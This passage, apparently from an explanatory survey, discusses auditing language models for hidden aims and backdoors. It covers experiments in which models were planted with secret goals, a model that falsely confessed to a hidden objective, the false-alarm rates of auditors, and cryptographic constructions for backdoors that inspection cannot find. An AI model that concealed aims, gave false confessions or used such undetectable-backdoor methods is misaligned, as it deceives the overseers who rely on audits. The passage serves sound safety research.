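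Internal evidence can be very clear once someone knows where to look. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave each of two models three hidden aims, such as promoting a made-up dessert called Lunaria Mousse. Certain internal features were on average 5 to 22 times as active when a model pursued its aim as in matched answers where it didn't. Suppressing those features eliminated the behaviour, and the matched answers still didn't show it. But the researchers used prompts they knew would bring out each aim, so the study doesn't show that an auditor without those prompts would have found anything.

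### False alarms

Most of these results measure how often auditors find a condition that is present. They give much less evidence about how often auditors report one that is absent, and that rate can be high. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had given a secret aim, 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden aims and training. The model gave false confessions on four, including that it had a hidden objective. This test didn't use the model's internals, but an auditor who relied on the confessions would accuse an ordinary model.

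An auditor's instructions also affect its conclusions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses an automated auditor that sees only a model's answers. Its instructions are to be decisive and name the most likely hidden behaviour even if the evidence is weak. It may report none only if the model's stated goals are scattered or generic and its answers show no consistent oddity. These instructions probably help the auditor find planted behaviours, but they also make false accusations more likely.

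False alarms matter most when hidden conditions are rare. Suppose an audit catches 90% of the models that have one and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If ten models in a thousand have a hidden condition, the audit will catch nine of them and flag 99 others, so only one in twelve flagged models will have one. The audit would still be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely. A clean result would lower the chance of a hidden condition from 1% to about 0.1%, provided that natural conditions are as easy to find as the planted ones used to measure the 90%.

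### Backdoors that nobody can find

Someone who hides a condition may be able to defeat any practical search for it. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved two results of this kind in 2022, each for a different level of access to the network.

The first, like Srivastava's cryptographic switch, defeats a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. An attacker adds to a network a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. With the secret key, the attacker can change any input slightly so that it carries a signature and the network gives whatever output the attacker wants. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered network differs from the original is as hard as forging a signature. But someone who reads the network's weights might well notice the component that checks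 signatures.

The second result holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. It covers a simpler learning method, random Fourier features, which picks a large set of random numbers and then trains only the last step of the calculation. The attacker trains the network normally but chooses the supposedly random numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, then without the key no efficient method can distinguish these numbers from random ones, or the backdoored network from a normal one. Probes, neuron descriptions and other practical inspections therefore cannot find the backdoor.

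This rules out a general guarantee that looking inside will reveal every hidden condition. We can conclude much less from it about conditions that arise in ordinary training. The second construction requires somebody to choose the random numbers using a secret key, whereas ordinary training has no key and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors. The proof also doesn't cover the large transformers behind chatbots, in which training changes every layer. In the fish recipes and the insecure code, the cue was an ordinary feature of the text, the kind that networks represent anyway, so someone looking inside has a reasonable chance of finding it.

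A buyer who gets a network from an untrusted supplier is in a worse position. Inspecting the finished weights may not be enough, and the buyer might have to insist on choosing the random numbers and repeating the training. Further training, like the second trigger in the experiments on models with software tools, may remove a backdoor that nobody has found, but it doesn't do so reliably.
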